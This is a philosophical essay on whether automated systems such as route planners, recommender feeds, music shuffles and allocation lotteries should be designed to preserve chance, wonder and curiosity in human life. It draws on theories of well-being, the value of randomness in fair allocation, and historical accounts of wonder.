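# Randomness and human wonder as design goals for automated systems

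## The claim and what it would take to make it good

Automated systems now make many small choices that people once made for themselves or left to luck, such as which road to take, which song to play next and which news story to read. Most of these systems minimize or maximize some measurable quantity, such as the time a driver spends on the road or a viewer spends on a video service. Some philosophers and computer scientists worry about what people lose as a result, and this worry has led to a proposal that engineers design such systems to keep chance, wonder, curiosity, creativity and deliberation in human life. Wonder here means absorbed attention to something beyond one's present understanding, with a wish to understand it or dwell on it. Curiosity is the desire to find out something one does not know. Creativity is making something both new and worthwhile, and deliberation is weighing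 reasons for oneself before deciding.

A thought experiment illustrates the worry in its simplest form. A man commutes by the shortest route every day because his phone shows it to him and he has no reason to go any other way. On some longer route he would have run into a stranger, and the meeting would have changed his life. By the software's measure every trip he took was a success, and his loss would not appear in any log of them.

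The moral is that a long-term benefit may require some short-term error. The idea of anti-fragility, the property of gaining from shocks and mistakes instead of merely surviving them, extends this to whole societies. A society that hands its decisions to systems tuned to avoid error could lose the variety and flexibility it needs for progress. This is an argument against heavy use of systems with short-term objectives, not against AI as such. It would not apply to a system with a different objective, or to a person who used the same system less. The story also proves little by itself. The longer route might just as well have led the man to a fatal accident, and many people without phones walk the same streets for thirty years. Supporting the claim would take a reason to expect that detours do more good than harm overall, and evidence that software narrows people's paths more than habit already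 does.

### Objectives and proxies

An objective is the quantity that a designer builds or trains a system to maximise. Travel time fits this definition if it is expressed as minutes saved. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), an account of Google's driving directions by one of the company's product managers, lists the factors used to choose a route, which include predicted traffic, the surface of the road, how large and direct it is, and reports of tolls, closures and accidents. In outline, a program of this kind treats the map as a network, gives each stretch of road a score that reflects such factors, and searches for the route with the lowest total. A good bookshop does not change a street's score because bookshops are not among the factors, though nobody decided against them.

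*Google Brings Gemini AI to Maps with New 3D Routes* (ARY News, 2026) reports that Google Maps users can now request scenic stops along a route in ordinary language. The service also explains why it recommends one road over another, though the reasons Jacobs gives in *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"* are the familiar ones of avoiding construction, bypassing congestion or shortening the trip. This helps drivers who think to ask for scenery, but it does less for the commuter, who could hardly have asked for a stranger he had never heard of.

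Recommender systems, which select and rank items for a particular person, work on the same principle with a different quantity. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such a system usually pulls candidates from a very large stock of videos, posts or products, scores each one and sorts them by score, with further layers for safety and content policy. On social media, the core of the score is a weighted sum of predictions, which *Recommended Selves* (2026) lists as likes, comments, shares and the time a user is likely to spend on the post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. A post that a user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of commenting on scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher even though the user is only a quarter as likely to like it.

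Designers cannot tell from a server log whether a video was worth someone's time, so they use engagement, the recorded use of a service, including likes and comments, as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. According to *Agentic AI*, the consumer platforms of the mid-2000s aimed mainly at relevance, meaning items related to what a person had searched for or used before. Engagement took over later. Instagram, for instance, replaced its newest-first feed with an engagement-based one in 2016. Behavioural data appealed to designers because it is plentiful, avoids arguments about what four stars means, and reflects what people do rather than what they say in surveys.

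People often do things they would not endorse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in bulk, mostly capture fast emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns what people react to but little about what they value on reflection. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) suggest treating engagement as evidence of value. The objective becomes the probability that a user values an item given everything the user did with it, and a click counts only as far as it affects that probability. The method needs at least one "anchor", a behaviour whose connection with value the designers already know. It is hard to think of an anchor for wonder, because a person struck by something may click on it or may put the phone down.

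### Worth having for its own sake

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it leads to, and final value when it is worth having for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs be met, and that this is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something that is good in itself, and everything earlier in the chain derives its value from it.

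The distinction matters in practice because software already contains a fair amount of variety, most of it for instrumental reasons. When the best-scoring posts for a user all come from one creator, a feed may reshuffle them to add diversity. *Recommended Selves* observes that this is typically done because diversity helps long-term engagement. If a test showed that monotony kept people longer, the same reasoning would justify removing the diversity. Someone who thinks that variety, or the wonder it sometimes brings, has final value would want to keep it even if people watched somewhat less.

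*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012; first published in 1983) separates the question of whether something is valued as an end or as a means from the question of whether its goodness lies in the thing itself or in its relations to other things. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, may be good for its own sake, but only because of what Lincoln did with it. An identical pen would not have the same value. The same could be true of chance meetings. If part of what people treasure about how they met is that nobody arranged it, a system that arranged an indistinguishable meeting would be supplying something different.

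### Three accounts of a good life

Whether wonder has final value depends on what makes a life go well as a whole, or "flourish". Philosophers usually sort the answers into theories based on pleasure, desire or a list of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the standard objections to each.

According to hedonism, a life is good to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Wonder counts because it is pleasant, and Jeremy Bentham, the theory's best-known early modern defender, would have measured it by its duration and intensity. Enough mild amusement would therefore outweigh any single experience of wonder. Critics object that simple hedonism implies an oyster's life would be better than eighty full human years if its faint pleasure lasted long enough. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind, which protects the value of wonder but leads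 people to question whether he was still a hedonist. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a different objection. The machine would give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without it really happening. If only pleasure matters, a convincing illusion of discovery is as good as a real discovery. Hedonists can answer that our distrust of the machine is a useful habit, because people who pursue their own pleasure directly tend to get less of it. But it does not follow that software pursuing pleasure for them would fail in the same way.

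Desire theories say that a life goes well when a person gets what they want. They became dominant through welfare economics, which took people's choices as evidence of their preferences, and the practice of counting clicks rests on much the same idea. The best-known problem cases resemble complaints about social media. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, which the user can always satisfy. A life on the drug contains a great many satisfied desires and seems no better for it. A common fix gives more weight to desires about the shape of one's whole life. In another case, an orphan monk who grew up in a monastery turns down work outside because he has no conception of it. A theory could handle his case by counting what he would want if he were fully informed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a true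 desire theory has to require desires the person actually has, or it becomes a list theory in disguise. This matters for wonder because nobody can want in advance the particular thing that will astonish them. But a person can have a general wish to come across things they would never have looked for, and a desire theory can account for wonder through such wishes. A designer is more likely to learn of them by asking people than by watching them click. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which combined surveys with exercises in which young American adults arranged news feeds, concludes that a ranking based on stated preferences is a promising complement to one based on engagement.

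List theories name several things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. William Frankena's long list of things good in themselves, which the encyclopedia reproduces in its entry on intrinsic value, includes knowledge, aesthetic experience, self-expression, and "adventure and novelty". Wonder and curiosity could be added with almost no argument, so the proposal fits most naturally with a list theory. But list theories are also the ones criticized as élitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither like it nor want it. A hybrid version partly answers this criticism by holding that an item on the list benefits a person only if they also take pleasure in it or desire it. That restriction is sensible for a designer, because it rules out imposing awe on people who neither enjoy nor want it.

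### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for the proposal runs like this.

1. Chance, wonder, curiosity, creativity and deliberation are parts of a good life, or conditions of one.
2. Systems that designers build for efficiency or engagement reduce them.
3. Designers can preserve them on purpose.
4. Designers can measure their success, and state the goal to a machine, without spoiling what they are after.
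5. Designers may pursue the goal on their users' behalf.

The words "or conditions" make the opening premise easier to accept, because chance may have no final value and still be how people find friendships and ideas that have it.

The claim that existing systems reduce these goods is empirical, and the evidence is mixed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders with 698 users, compared the stories displayed with the stories people opened. It measured variety using entropy, which rises as items spread more evenly, and found 0.835 for the stories displayed and 0.540 for those opened. A gap remained after adjusting for the different numbers of stories. At least in this group, readers narrowed the selection further than the software had. The navigation example also partly counts against the claim, because Lau describes software creating a detour by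 sending a driver off their typical road to avoid a jam.

Of these goods, serendipity is the one designers seem least able to preserve on purpose. It is an unsought and unexpected encounter that a person comes to value, and planning for the unsought sounds like a contradiction. Such goods are also hard to measure. The Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes the difficulty as one of expressing high-level values in low-level data such as clicks. Short tests can also mislead. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied exploration, which means showing people items whose appeal the system is unsure of, on a very large short-video platform. Ordinary trials, which compare two versions of a service over a limited period, often found that exploration left engagement flat or lowered it. Su and colleagues therefore designed experiments to trace how exploration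 enlarges the stock of available content, and how the larger stock later affects users' experience. Part of this counterpart to the commuter's loss can thus be measured, although measuring experience on a platform still falls short of measuring a good life.

Even a complete and correct list of goods would not establish the last premise, about acting on users' behalf. A person can hold a demanding view of what makes life go well and still object to anyone imposing it, and autonomy may itself be on the list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. One way to ease this worry is to give users control. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) proposes a recommender that explores when the user wants it to. In its tests, exploratory lists won up to 72.7% of comparisons when the system had fifty past interactions to draw on, but lost when it had only ten. However, the tests used language models in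 place of users, and the models' choices are weak evidence of how much novelty people want.

### What "built in" can mean

Much of the disagreement over these premises comes from running together different things a designer might do.

A designer can add a random step to the system. *PIE* (2023) reports an experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service, in which a probabilistic layer inserted unfamiliar material into people's sessions until it made up roughly 6% of the videos they saw. A random step is easy to add and needs no definition of wonder, but it doesn't guarantee that what turns up is worth seeing. The randomness was also meant to benefit the system as well as the viewer, since half of the experiment's design compared a ranking model that had learned from the exploratory data with one that had not.

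A designer can instead add a term to the objective. Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014), in *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, did this for walks in London. They divided the centre of the city into 532 squares, each 200 metres across, and scored them using votes from some 3,300 people, who compared pairs of street scenes and picked the more beautiful, quieter or happier one. Their program examines the shortest paths between two points in order of length, stops when looking further brings too little improvement, and chooses the path whose squares rank best on average. Over 190 trips between landmarks, the chosen routes were on average 12% longer than the shortest, which added about seven and a half minutes. The routes chosen for beauty scored 30% higher on beauty than the shortest routes. The detours were proportionally longer on short trips, adding about 40% to a one-kilometre walk.

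The London routes are a real improvement on the shortest path, but they involve no chance. Anyone who asks for the beautiful way from Euston Square to the Tate Modern will get the same streets every time. A term in the objective secures the quality that someone thought to score. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets users set such terms themselves, with a slider for each of several values, and reorders their feed to match. It works only on posts that the platform's engagement-driven ranking has already selected, so a user who asks for more of some value gets the best matches from that selection.

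The remaining possibility is to keep the software out of some choices altogether, without adding randomness or scoring beauty. A map might show the streets and recommend no route, for example. Rousse (2025), in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, gives a reason for doing this. He asks whether people can properly look after what matters to them while they are trying to optimise and control it, and he points to friendships that break down when the friends manage them as a series of transactions. If he is right, a better objective will not help, because the harm comes from having one. Leaving choices alone is also easier to justify, because it requires no measure of wonder or way to state it to a machine, and it involves little acting on anyone's behalf. But it cannot bring about a meeting, or a view of the river, for someone who would have walked the same way to work anyway.

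## Randomness and what chance is good for

People call several different things random, and a random step in a program does not supply all of them.

A process is random, as the term is used here, when chance determines each outcome and the possible outcomes have given probabilities. The probabilities need not be equal, so rolling a loaded die is random too. An event is unpredictable to a particular observer when that observer cannot foresee it. Variety is how much the items in a collection differ from one another, and novelty is being new to a particular person or system.

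Chance, unpredictability, variety and novelty can each occur without the others. Suppose a listener owns ten songs by one band, knows them all well, shuffles them and reads the order off the screen. The order is random, but she knows what is coming, and the songs are neither varied nor new to her. If her brother carefully picks the next song from the same ten, she may be unable to guess it, even though he left nothing to chance. A mixtape of ten artists that she has played every week for years has variety but none of the other three. A new album by her favourite band, played in the order printed on the sleeve, gives her novelty, but she knows which track comes next.

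Philosophers disagree about how to define randomness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that people ordinarily call things random when they happen haphazardly, unpredictably or by chance, which are distinct notions. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposes treating randomness as a special case of unpredictability. Some mathematicians apply the word to a finished result, calling a sequence random if it has no short description. As the philosopher Thomas Icard points out, a chance process can produce an orderly result, and there may be ways to get a disorderly one without chance.

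The disagreement has practical consequences in software. The music service Spotify shuffles songs with a program called the Mersenne Twister, which computes its numbers from a starting value, or seed. Anyone who had the seed and the program could work out the whole order in advance, although Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) calls the result completely unpredictable. Who knows the seed hardly matters for music, but it would matter a great deal in a lottery for hospital beds.

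### Why a fair shuffle sounds rigged

A randomly shuffled playlist of 100 songs, ten by each of ten artists, contains 99 adjacent pairs. Whichever song comes first in a pair, 9 of the other 99 songs are by the same artist, so the probability of a match is 9/99, or one in eleven. Averages can be added even when the events affect one another, so the expected number of same-artist pairs is 99 × 9/99 = 9. Most shuffles will have between six and twelve. Runs of three are also common. One could start in any of 98 places, each with a probability of 9/99 × 8/98, which gives an average of about 0.73 per shuffle, or about three runs over four shuffles.

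Listeners mistook such runs for faults. The journalist Steven Levy wrote in *Newsweek* in 2005 that his iPod seemed to favour the band Steely Dan. In *Does Your iPod Really Play Favorites?*, Froelich, Duckworth and Culhane (2009) calculated how a fair shuffle would treat his library of about 3,000 songs, about 50 of them by Steely Dan. The band would appear by the 41st song in half of all shuffles, and by the seventh in 11%. Levy was also disturbed to find three tracks from one album among 120 randomly selected songs. The probability of that is about 1% for a particular twelve-song album. But he would have been just as struck by any other album, and in a library of 250 such albums, the probability that at least one supplies three or more songs is about 94%.

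One of his complaints did describe something unlikely. He said that Steely Dan always seemed to come up two or three times in the first hour, which should happen in only about 4% of random shuffles. So Froelich and colleagues tested their own iPods, and they found no evidence that the shuffle was not random. They suspect that people remember the coincidences that mean something to them and forget the rest.

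The companies changed their software anyway. Apple (2005) announced a "Smart Shuffle" setting that let users adjust how random the order was. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) describes a method that spreads each artist's songs across the playlist. Four songs by one band would be about a quarter of the list apart, with the gaps varying randomly between about 20% and 30% so that the spacing isn't obvious. Spotify later returned to a purely random order, which it says it used for the five years before November 2025. Complaints about repetition led it to change the program again. The program now generates several random orders, lowers the score of each one if recently played songs come early, and plays the order with the highest score. This is the default for paying users, who can still choose the purely random version.

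Spotify's new method makes some orders more likely than others because it picks the freshest of several random candidates, though the company presents it as leaving the mathematics of randomness alone. Spotify earlier attributed the complaints to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a result becomes "due" when it has not come up for a while. Some listeners probably do make that mistake, but others may just have wanted variety and called it randomness because the button said "shuffle".

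### Finding what a plan would miss

The most familiar reason for wanting real chance is that it turns up things nobody would have planned for. Planners look where they expect to find something. Suppose a firm hires the ten highest-scoring applicants out of a hundred each year, and its scoring program wrongly marks down people who have changed careers. None of them gets a job, so the firm never sees how well they would have worked and has no records to show that the program is wrong. If it fills one of the ten places by lot from the next twenty people on the list, it will sometimes hire a career-changer and can then discover the error.

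In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make a side argument that decision-makers stop learning when they always choose the same candidates. Choosing at random is one remedy, but a firm that already suspected it was misjudging career-changers could hire one deliberately and find out sooner. A random draw is most useful when nobody knows which assumption is wrong. Each draw that reveals nothing wastes resources, so at some point further exploration is no longer worthwhile.

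### Dividing what people cannot share

Jain and colleagues argue, mainly on grounds of fairness, that chance should often settle part of the outcome when software helps to distribute something scarce, such as jobs or medical treatment. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something when others owe it to her for reasons of fairness, perhaps because of her need or merit. If two patients have waited equally long for one kidney and are alike in every other relevant way, their claims are equal, and handing the kidney to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives the loser a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

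Claims are seldom exactly equal. Broome finds it implausible that someone who would get an even chance with an equal claim should get none because her claim is slightly weaker. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances and those with weaker claims still have some. In the simplest version, a person's chance in each draw is her claim divided by the total claims of everyone still in the draw. If claims are proportional to the probability of surviving, and two patients have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the first has a 51% chance of getting the kidney.

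Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects that a weighted lottery goes wrong when some claims are much stronger than others. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to a patient with a 99% chance of surviving and another with a 1% chance. The weighted lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred, which seems very unfair to the first. They respond with a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, for example, the top 125 might get places outright while the next 250 draw lots for the other 125. This avoids absurd results at the extremes, but it brings back the problem Broome started with, because the 375th applicant has about an even chance and the 376th has none.

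The argument is stronger when the scores are uncertain. The same paper uses records of 78,294 people in Switzerland who were unemployed in 2003 and received no assistance, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. If a program had selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63% of its selections would have been correct. Replacing half of those selections with a lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8%. Another method trained eleven versions of a model on samples of the data. People selected by every version got a place, and people selected by only some versions entered a lottery, with chances that matched the share of versions that selected them. For one type of model, this method allocated about a third of the places by lottery and lowered the share of correct selections by 0.2%.

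These losses are small partly because there was room to help a quarter of the people. The results were similar in the Swiss data when that share was varied, but in simulations where the strength of every claim was known, the loss grew as places became scarcer. The most effective Swiss programmes had room for fewer than 5% of the unemployed.

Chance also helps when many institutions rely on the same software. Suppose three employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranking. Three-quarters of the applicants then get no interview. If each employer drew its quarter in a separate, unweighted lottery, that share would fall to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The number of interviews would stay the same, but more people would get one. Jain and colleagues point out that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of hiring software. In their simulations with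 more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of the expected benefit reduced the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%.

Someone who cares only about results can reject all this, because to them a losing ticket is worth nothing. One reply is that a lottery may not lead to worse results, since the scores were never accurate enough to separate the candidates. That is a good reply in close cases, but not when the scores are reliable and far apart.

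### Something to interpret

People can also value a random result for what they make of it. Leong, Vetere and Howard (2006), in *Randomness as a resource for design*, collected 113 self-reports from people listening to music and found that randomness could produce feelings such as being refreshed. Self-reports cannot show whether listeners were responding to chance itself or to songs they had not picked. Leong, Howard and Vetere (2008) argue that shuffle spares people an unpleasant choice when they have a lot of music and no strong preference, provided they can still adjust how random it is. Liang, in *Designing for Unexpected Encounters with Digital Products*, puts more weight on the user's role. After long-term trials of three mobile apps, he describes a serendipitous encounter as one in which a person makes sense of something unexpected.

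Tarot is a purer case, because the cards have no causal connection with the question. A reader asks about a job or a relationship, draws cards from a shuffled deck and works out what their symbols might mean for it. For *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve readers in North America who use AI in their practice, for about an hour each. In their account, the draw has authority because the reader did not choose the cards. Some readers believe a higher force guides the cards. Others use them to think about themselves, and an arbitrary card can interrupt their habitual thoughts.

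Most of the readers tried to interpret the cards before consulting a chatbot, which they used to get past doubts or find a different reading. Three left the whole interpretation to the AI and considered the cards themselves only afterwards. Some, mostly the more experienced, worried that relying on AI would weaken their intuition. Several also let software draw the cards. One asked for a random number generator, and another treated the chatbot's factual errors as part of the reading, like a card that falls out of the deck.

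A chatbot's answers are partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called sampling temperature, but they also depend on what the user has typed. One tarot reader suspected that the AI was telling them what they wanted to hear and that its readings were less random than they seemed. A shuffled deck doesn't respond to what the user says, and Prock and colleagues recommend that designers put randomness back into generative systems. They mention an earlier artwork whose makers set an image program's random seeds with a physical bingo cage. The evidence for the recommendation is thin because the twelve people interviewed had already chosen to use AI, so they cannot represent tarot readers, many of whom dislike it. The interviews also did not compare random cards with cards that a stranger had secretly picked.

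### Chance as a limit on control

Chance can also protect people from those who have power over them. The sociologist Max Weber used the term "rationalisation" for the long historical process in which calculable and efficient methods replace tradition and chance. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, see government AI as a continuation of this process. They imagine a state that has agreed to reduce inequality and gives the task to a learning system. The system tries out taxes on the population, observes how people respond and adjusts. Even if it worked as intended, it would push aside other political values and treat citizens as experimental subjects.

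They add that chance and officials' discretion have always softened the effect of laws. An inspector excuses a late form, or nobody happens to check. If governments applied every rule consistently, people might find that they are uncomfortable with the rules. This could be a reason to keep some inconsistency in enforcement, or to fix the rules.

Sparks and Jayaram take the opposing view in *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Mökander and Schroeder discuss and partly accept. An official who can waive a penalty can also refuse to, so the person facing the penalty depends on that official's will. Automation removes this dependence, so Sparks and Jayaram think we should support it for the same reasons we support the rule of law.

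This objection is stronger against discretion than against chance. An inspector's decisions may be unpredictable to a citizen, but they are not random and may follow a prejudice. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about judges, who often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. That inconsistency does not distribute outcomes according to people's claims, and bias can concentrate bad outcomes on people who are already disadvantaged. A lottery with published odds avoids both the inspector's prejudice and the planner's control. If a tax office chooses whom to audit by lot, no official can use an audit to punish an enemy.

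This works only if people can check that the draw is not rigged. Apple never released its shuffle code, and Froelich and colleagues describe the theories people formed about it. The Independent reports that some Spotify users suspected record labels of paying to have their artists played more often. Such suspicions are harmless with a playlist, but the operator of a public lottery that nobody could inspect would have as much power as before.

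### The dice and the planner

The benefits of chance described so far come from what it leads to. To test whether chance also has final value, meaning value for its own sake, we can compare two days that differ only in how their events came about. On both days, a woman walks down the same unfamiliar street, hears the same song in a café and gets talking to the same stranger. Dice settled these events on one day, and a planner arranged them on the other, taking care to produce a day that dice might have produced. She never learns which day she had, and the consequences are the same. If randomness has final value, the day with the dice was better.

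A hedonist would call the days equally good because they felt the same, though many people would still prefer the dice. But the planned day both lacks chance and has somebody managing the woman's life without telling her. A third day can separate these two differences. Suppose the digits of pi settle the same events, through a rule that nobody devised with her in mind. The digits are fixed, so this day has neither chance nor a planner. She seems to lose nothing compared with the dice, and if so, the trouble with the planned day was the planner rather than the absence of chance.

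A defender of randomness might answer that the day with the dice was open until each roll, whereas pi had settled the other day in advance. That view is coherent, but it values an open future, and dice are only one way to have one. The simpler conclusion is that randomness has instrumental value. It may also be needed for other things that people value for their own sake, such as a meeting that nobody arranged, although such a meeting could also happen on the day governed by pi.

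### Where added chance does harm

Chance has no place in a decision when each case has a right answer that does not depend on anyone else's claim. A doctor sets a drug's dose by factors such as the patient's weight and kidney function. Varying the dose at random would add error without giving any other patient a better chance. Doctors may still assign treatments by lot in a clinical trial, because they do not yet know which is better and the patients have agreed to take part.

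Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice for a related reason. Defendants are not competing for a limited supply of acquittals, and a court has to judge each of them on the evidence. A court could reasonably assign judges by lot, since no defendant has a claim to a particular judge, but a random verdict would be unjust even if every defendant faced the same odds.

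## Wonder and curiosity

Wonder is more plausibly worth having for its own sake than chance is. A person could easily not care whether dice or the digits of pi determined the events of a pleasant day, but would find it much harder to be indifferent between a life with some wonder and a similar life with none. But philosophers have used the word "wonder" for anything from a dizzy spell to a lasting habit of attention, and some thought a sensible person should mostly outgrow it.

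### From Plato's puzzle to Smith's fossil

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (available in English on Perseus), Socrates puts three principles to Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician: nothing grows or shrinks while it stays equal to itself, nothing changes size unless it gains or loses something, and nothing can be what it was not before without having become so. Yet Socrates is taller than Theaetetus one year and shorter the next, because Theaetetus has grown, while Socrates has lost nothing. Theaetetus says he is lost in wonder and his head swims. Socrates takes this as the mark of a philosopher, "since wonder is the only beginning of philosophy".

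A modern reader may resolve the puzzle by noticing that "shorter than Theaetetus" describes a relation between two people, so it can become true of Socrates when only Theaetetus changes. Until someone points this out, the principles and the boy's growth both look undeniable. Gastaldi (2019), in *Meraviglia e conoscenza alle origini della filosofia*, stresses how uncomfortable this puzzlement is. She argues that for Plato, wonder affects mind and body together, and that it upsets and paralyses people.

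Aristotle gives a calmer account of wonder in the Perseus translation of his *Metaphysics*. People begin by wondering at obvious puzzles and gradually move on to the moon, the stars and the origin of the universe. Someone who wonders feels ignorant and wants to escape that ignorance. Aristotle concludes that people first pursued this kind of knowledge for its own sake, noting that they started only when they already had nearly all the necessities of life. Having those necessities allowed them to inquire without a practical purpose, but they may still have had one.

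René Descartes, in *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), defines wonder as a sudden surprise that makes the soul focus on things that seem unusual to it. He ranks it first among the passions because we can feel it before we know whether its object is good or bad for us. Wonder helps us remember things. We have other motives for remembering what helps or harms us, but only wonder or a deliberate effort of attention makes us remember what is merely odd. Excessive wonder becomes astonishment, which leaves a person as still as a statue and able to see only the side of the object that first faced him.

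The economist Adam Smith explained wonder by the way people sort things. In his essay on the history of astronomy, published posthumously in *Essays on Philosophical Subjects* (1795), he observes that we like to put whatever we meet into a class of things that resemble it. When a naturalist is handed a fossil that fits none of the classes he knows, he searches through them all in his imagination without finding a place for it. Smith identifies wonder with this fruitless search and the emotion that goes with it, whose symptoms include staring and holding one's breath. The feeling ends when the naturalist finds a place for the fossil, even if he has to invent a class for oddities.

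Familiar things can prompt wonder too, although Smith ties it to novelty. The philosopher Helen De Cruz uses the term "firstness" for the sense of meeting a familiar thing as if for the first time. She discusses it in *That Sudden Surprise of the Soul*, an excerpt from her book *Wonderstruck* (2024) published in Church Life Journal. One of her examples is David Hume's billiard balls. Someone who has watched thousands of collisions may suddenly notice that he has never seen one ball *make* another move, only one movement followed by another. The collisions are familiar, but they now exceed his understanding. A service could therefore offer new items all day and prompt very little wonder.

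### Surprise, awe and curiosity

Descartes treats surprise as part of wonder, whereas Smith separates them, and Smith's examples are convincing. We wonder at an eclipse even when we know from an almanac when it will happen. We are surprised to meet an old friend where we did not expect him, but we do not wonder at him.

Awe is harder to separate from wonder. De Cruz notes that ancient Greek and Latin writers used the same words for both. Keltner and Haidt (2003), in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, propose that all clear cases of awe combine perceived vastness with a need for accommodation, meaning the person cannot fit the experience into their existing mental structures. The vastness need not be physical. The John Templeton Foundation, a charity that funds research on such subjects, gives the examples of standing at the edge of the Pacific and learning about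 black holes in a classroom.

The need for accommodation closely resembles the naturalist's trouble with his fossil, so vastness is mainly what sets awe apart. In 1665 the English scientist Robert Hooke published a large engraving of a flea as seen through his microscope, and praised its "polish'd suit of sable armour". A reader could be absorbed in that picture without any sense of vastness. Awe also varies more in how pleasant it is. Keltner and Haidt attribute this variation to five further judgements, about threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. De Cruz quotes a French dialogue of 1686, by Bernard de Fontenelle, in which a philosopher tells a marquise that every star may have its own planets. The idea terrifies her, but he says he breathes more freely in so large a universe.

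Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. This explains why curiosity can be intense and impulsive, why it passes quickly, and why getting the answer often disappoints. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, tie curiosity to specific questions that have caught a person's attention. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020) add that the prospect of discovery also draws curious people, so whether curiosity feels good or bad depends on which motive is stronger.

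The size of the gap in a person's knowledge matters too. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on learning, describes an experiment in which people were least curious when they had no clue to an answer or were too sure they already knew it. Smith thought that wonder was greatest when nothing in memory resembled the object. He did not run experiments, and trivia questions are hard to compare with fossils, but the contrast between curiosity and wonder is plausible. Curiosity needs a gap that looks possible to close, whereas people can wonder why there is a universe without expecting to find out.

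### What an answer leaves behind

If answers ended wonder as reliably as they end curiosity, any machine that answered questions well would leave people with less wonder. Aristotle seems to think that answers do end wonder. In a later passage, given in W. D. Ross's translation in the *Aristotle Bilingual Anthology*, he says that inquiry begins in wonder but must end in the opposite and better state. His main example is that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, which seems wonderful to people who have not seen the reason.

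Suppose some unit fits exactly *d* times into a square's diagonal and *s* times into its side, and that it is the largest such unit. Then *d* and *s* cannot both be even, because a unit twice as long would also fit. By Pythagoras's theorem, *d*² = 2*s*², so *d*² is even, which makes *d* even, say 2*k*. Then 4*k*² = 2*s*², so *s*² = 2*k*², and *s* is also even. This is a contradiction, so no unit fits exactly into both the diagonal and the side.

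Anyone who follows this proof is no longer curious about whether a common unit exists. Aristotle says that a geometer would be surprised only to find one. But the geometer may still stop to think about the result years later. A child can draw the two lines in a few seconds, and a short argument rules out every possible unit, including those too small for any instrument to detect. Smith would probably call this admiration, since he reserves "wonder" for what is new and singular. That is partly a dispute about words, but the proof also leaves something to understand, because the geometer can still ask what kind of thing a length is if whole numbers and their ratios cannot capture it.

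Answers also give people more to wonder at. A girl who asks why the sky went dark at noon learns that the moon passed in front of the sun. She may then learn that the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away, which is why the moon covers it so neatly. De Cruz thinks science works like this. The telescope showed that Jupiter had moons, and people began to ask who might live out there. In *Why Wonder is the Beginning of Wisdom*, Burton (2014) allows for a kind of wonder that comes with insight, separate from the puzzled kind that Francis Bacon called "broken knowledge".

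These points don't apply to every question. Someone who wants the name of an actor in an old comedy film is satisfied once they have it, because the question involved no wonder.

### The case for wonder in a good life

One argument for wonder is that it directs attention to things a person has no other reason to notice. Descartes makes this point when discussing memory, and adds that people with no natural inclination to wonder are usually very ignorant. Wonder can also lead to large inquiries. Nicolas Malebranche was 26 when he picked up a book by Descartes at a Paris bookstall, and De Cruz relates that his heart beat so hard he had to keep putting the book down to breathe. He later became one of the best-known philosophers of his century. De Cruz also quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who doubts that people would pursue science, religion or art without wonder.

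Prinz's claim is too strong as history. The introduction to Smith's essays contrasts Smith with the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who gave more weight to need and use in explaining discoveries. People have surveyed land in order to tax it. Wonder is one source of inquiry among several, though it may be the main source of inquiry that nobody pays for.

Wonder may also make people less concerned with themselves. The Templeton Foundation says that awe turns attention away from the self and toward others, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has described wonder in similar terms. In De Cruz's examples, however, wonder leads people to think about themselves. Blaise Pascal, for instance, asks his reader to picture the earth as a point in the heavens, then to imagine whole universes inside a mite, and finally to ask what a human being is between the two. But thinking about how small one is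 differs from worrying about one's reputation, and could easily replace that worry.

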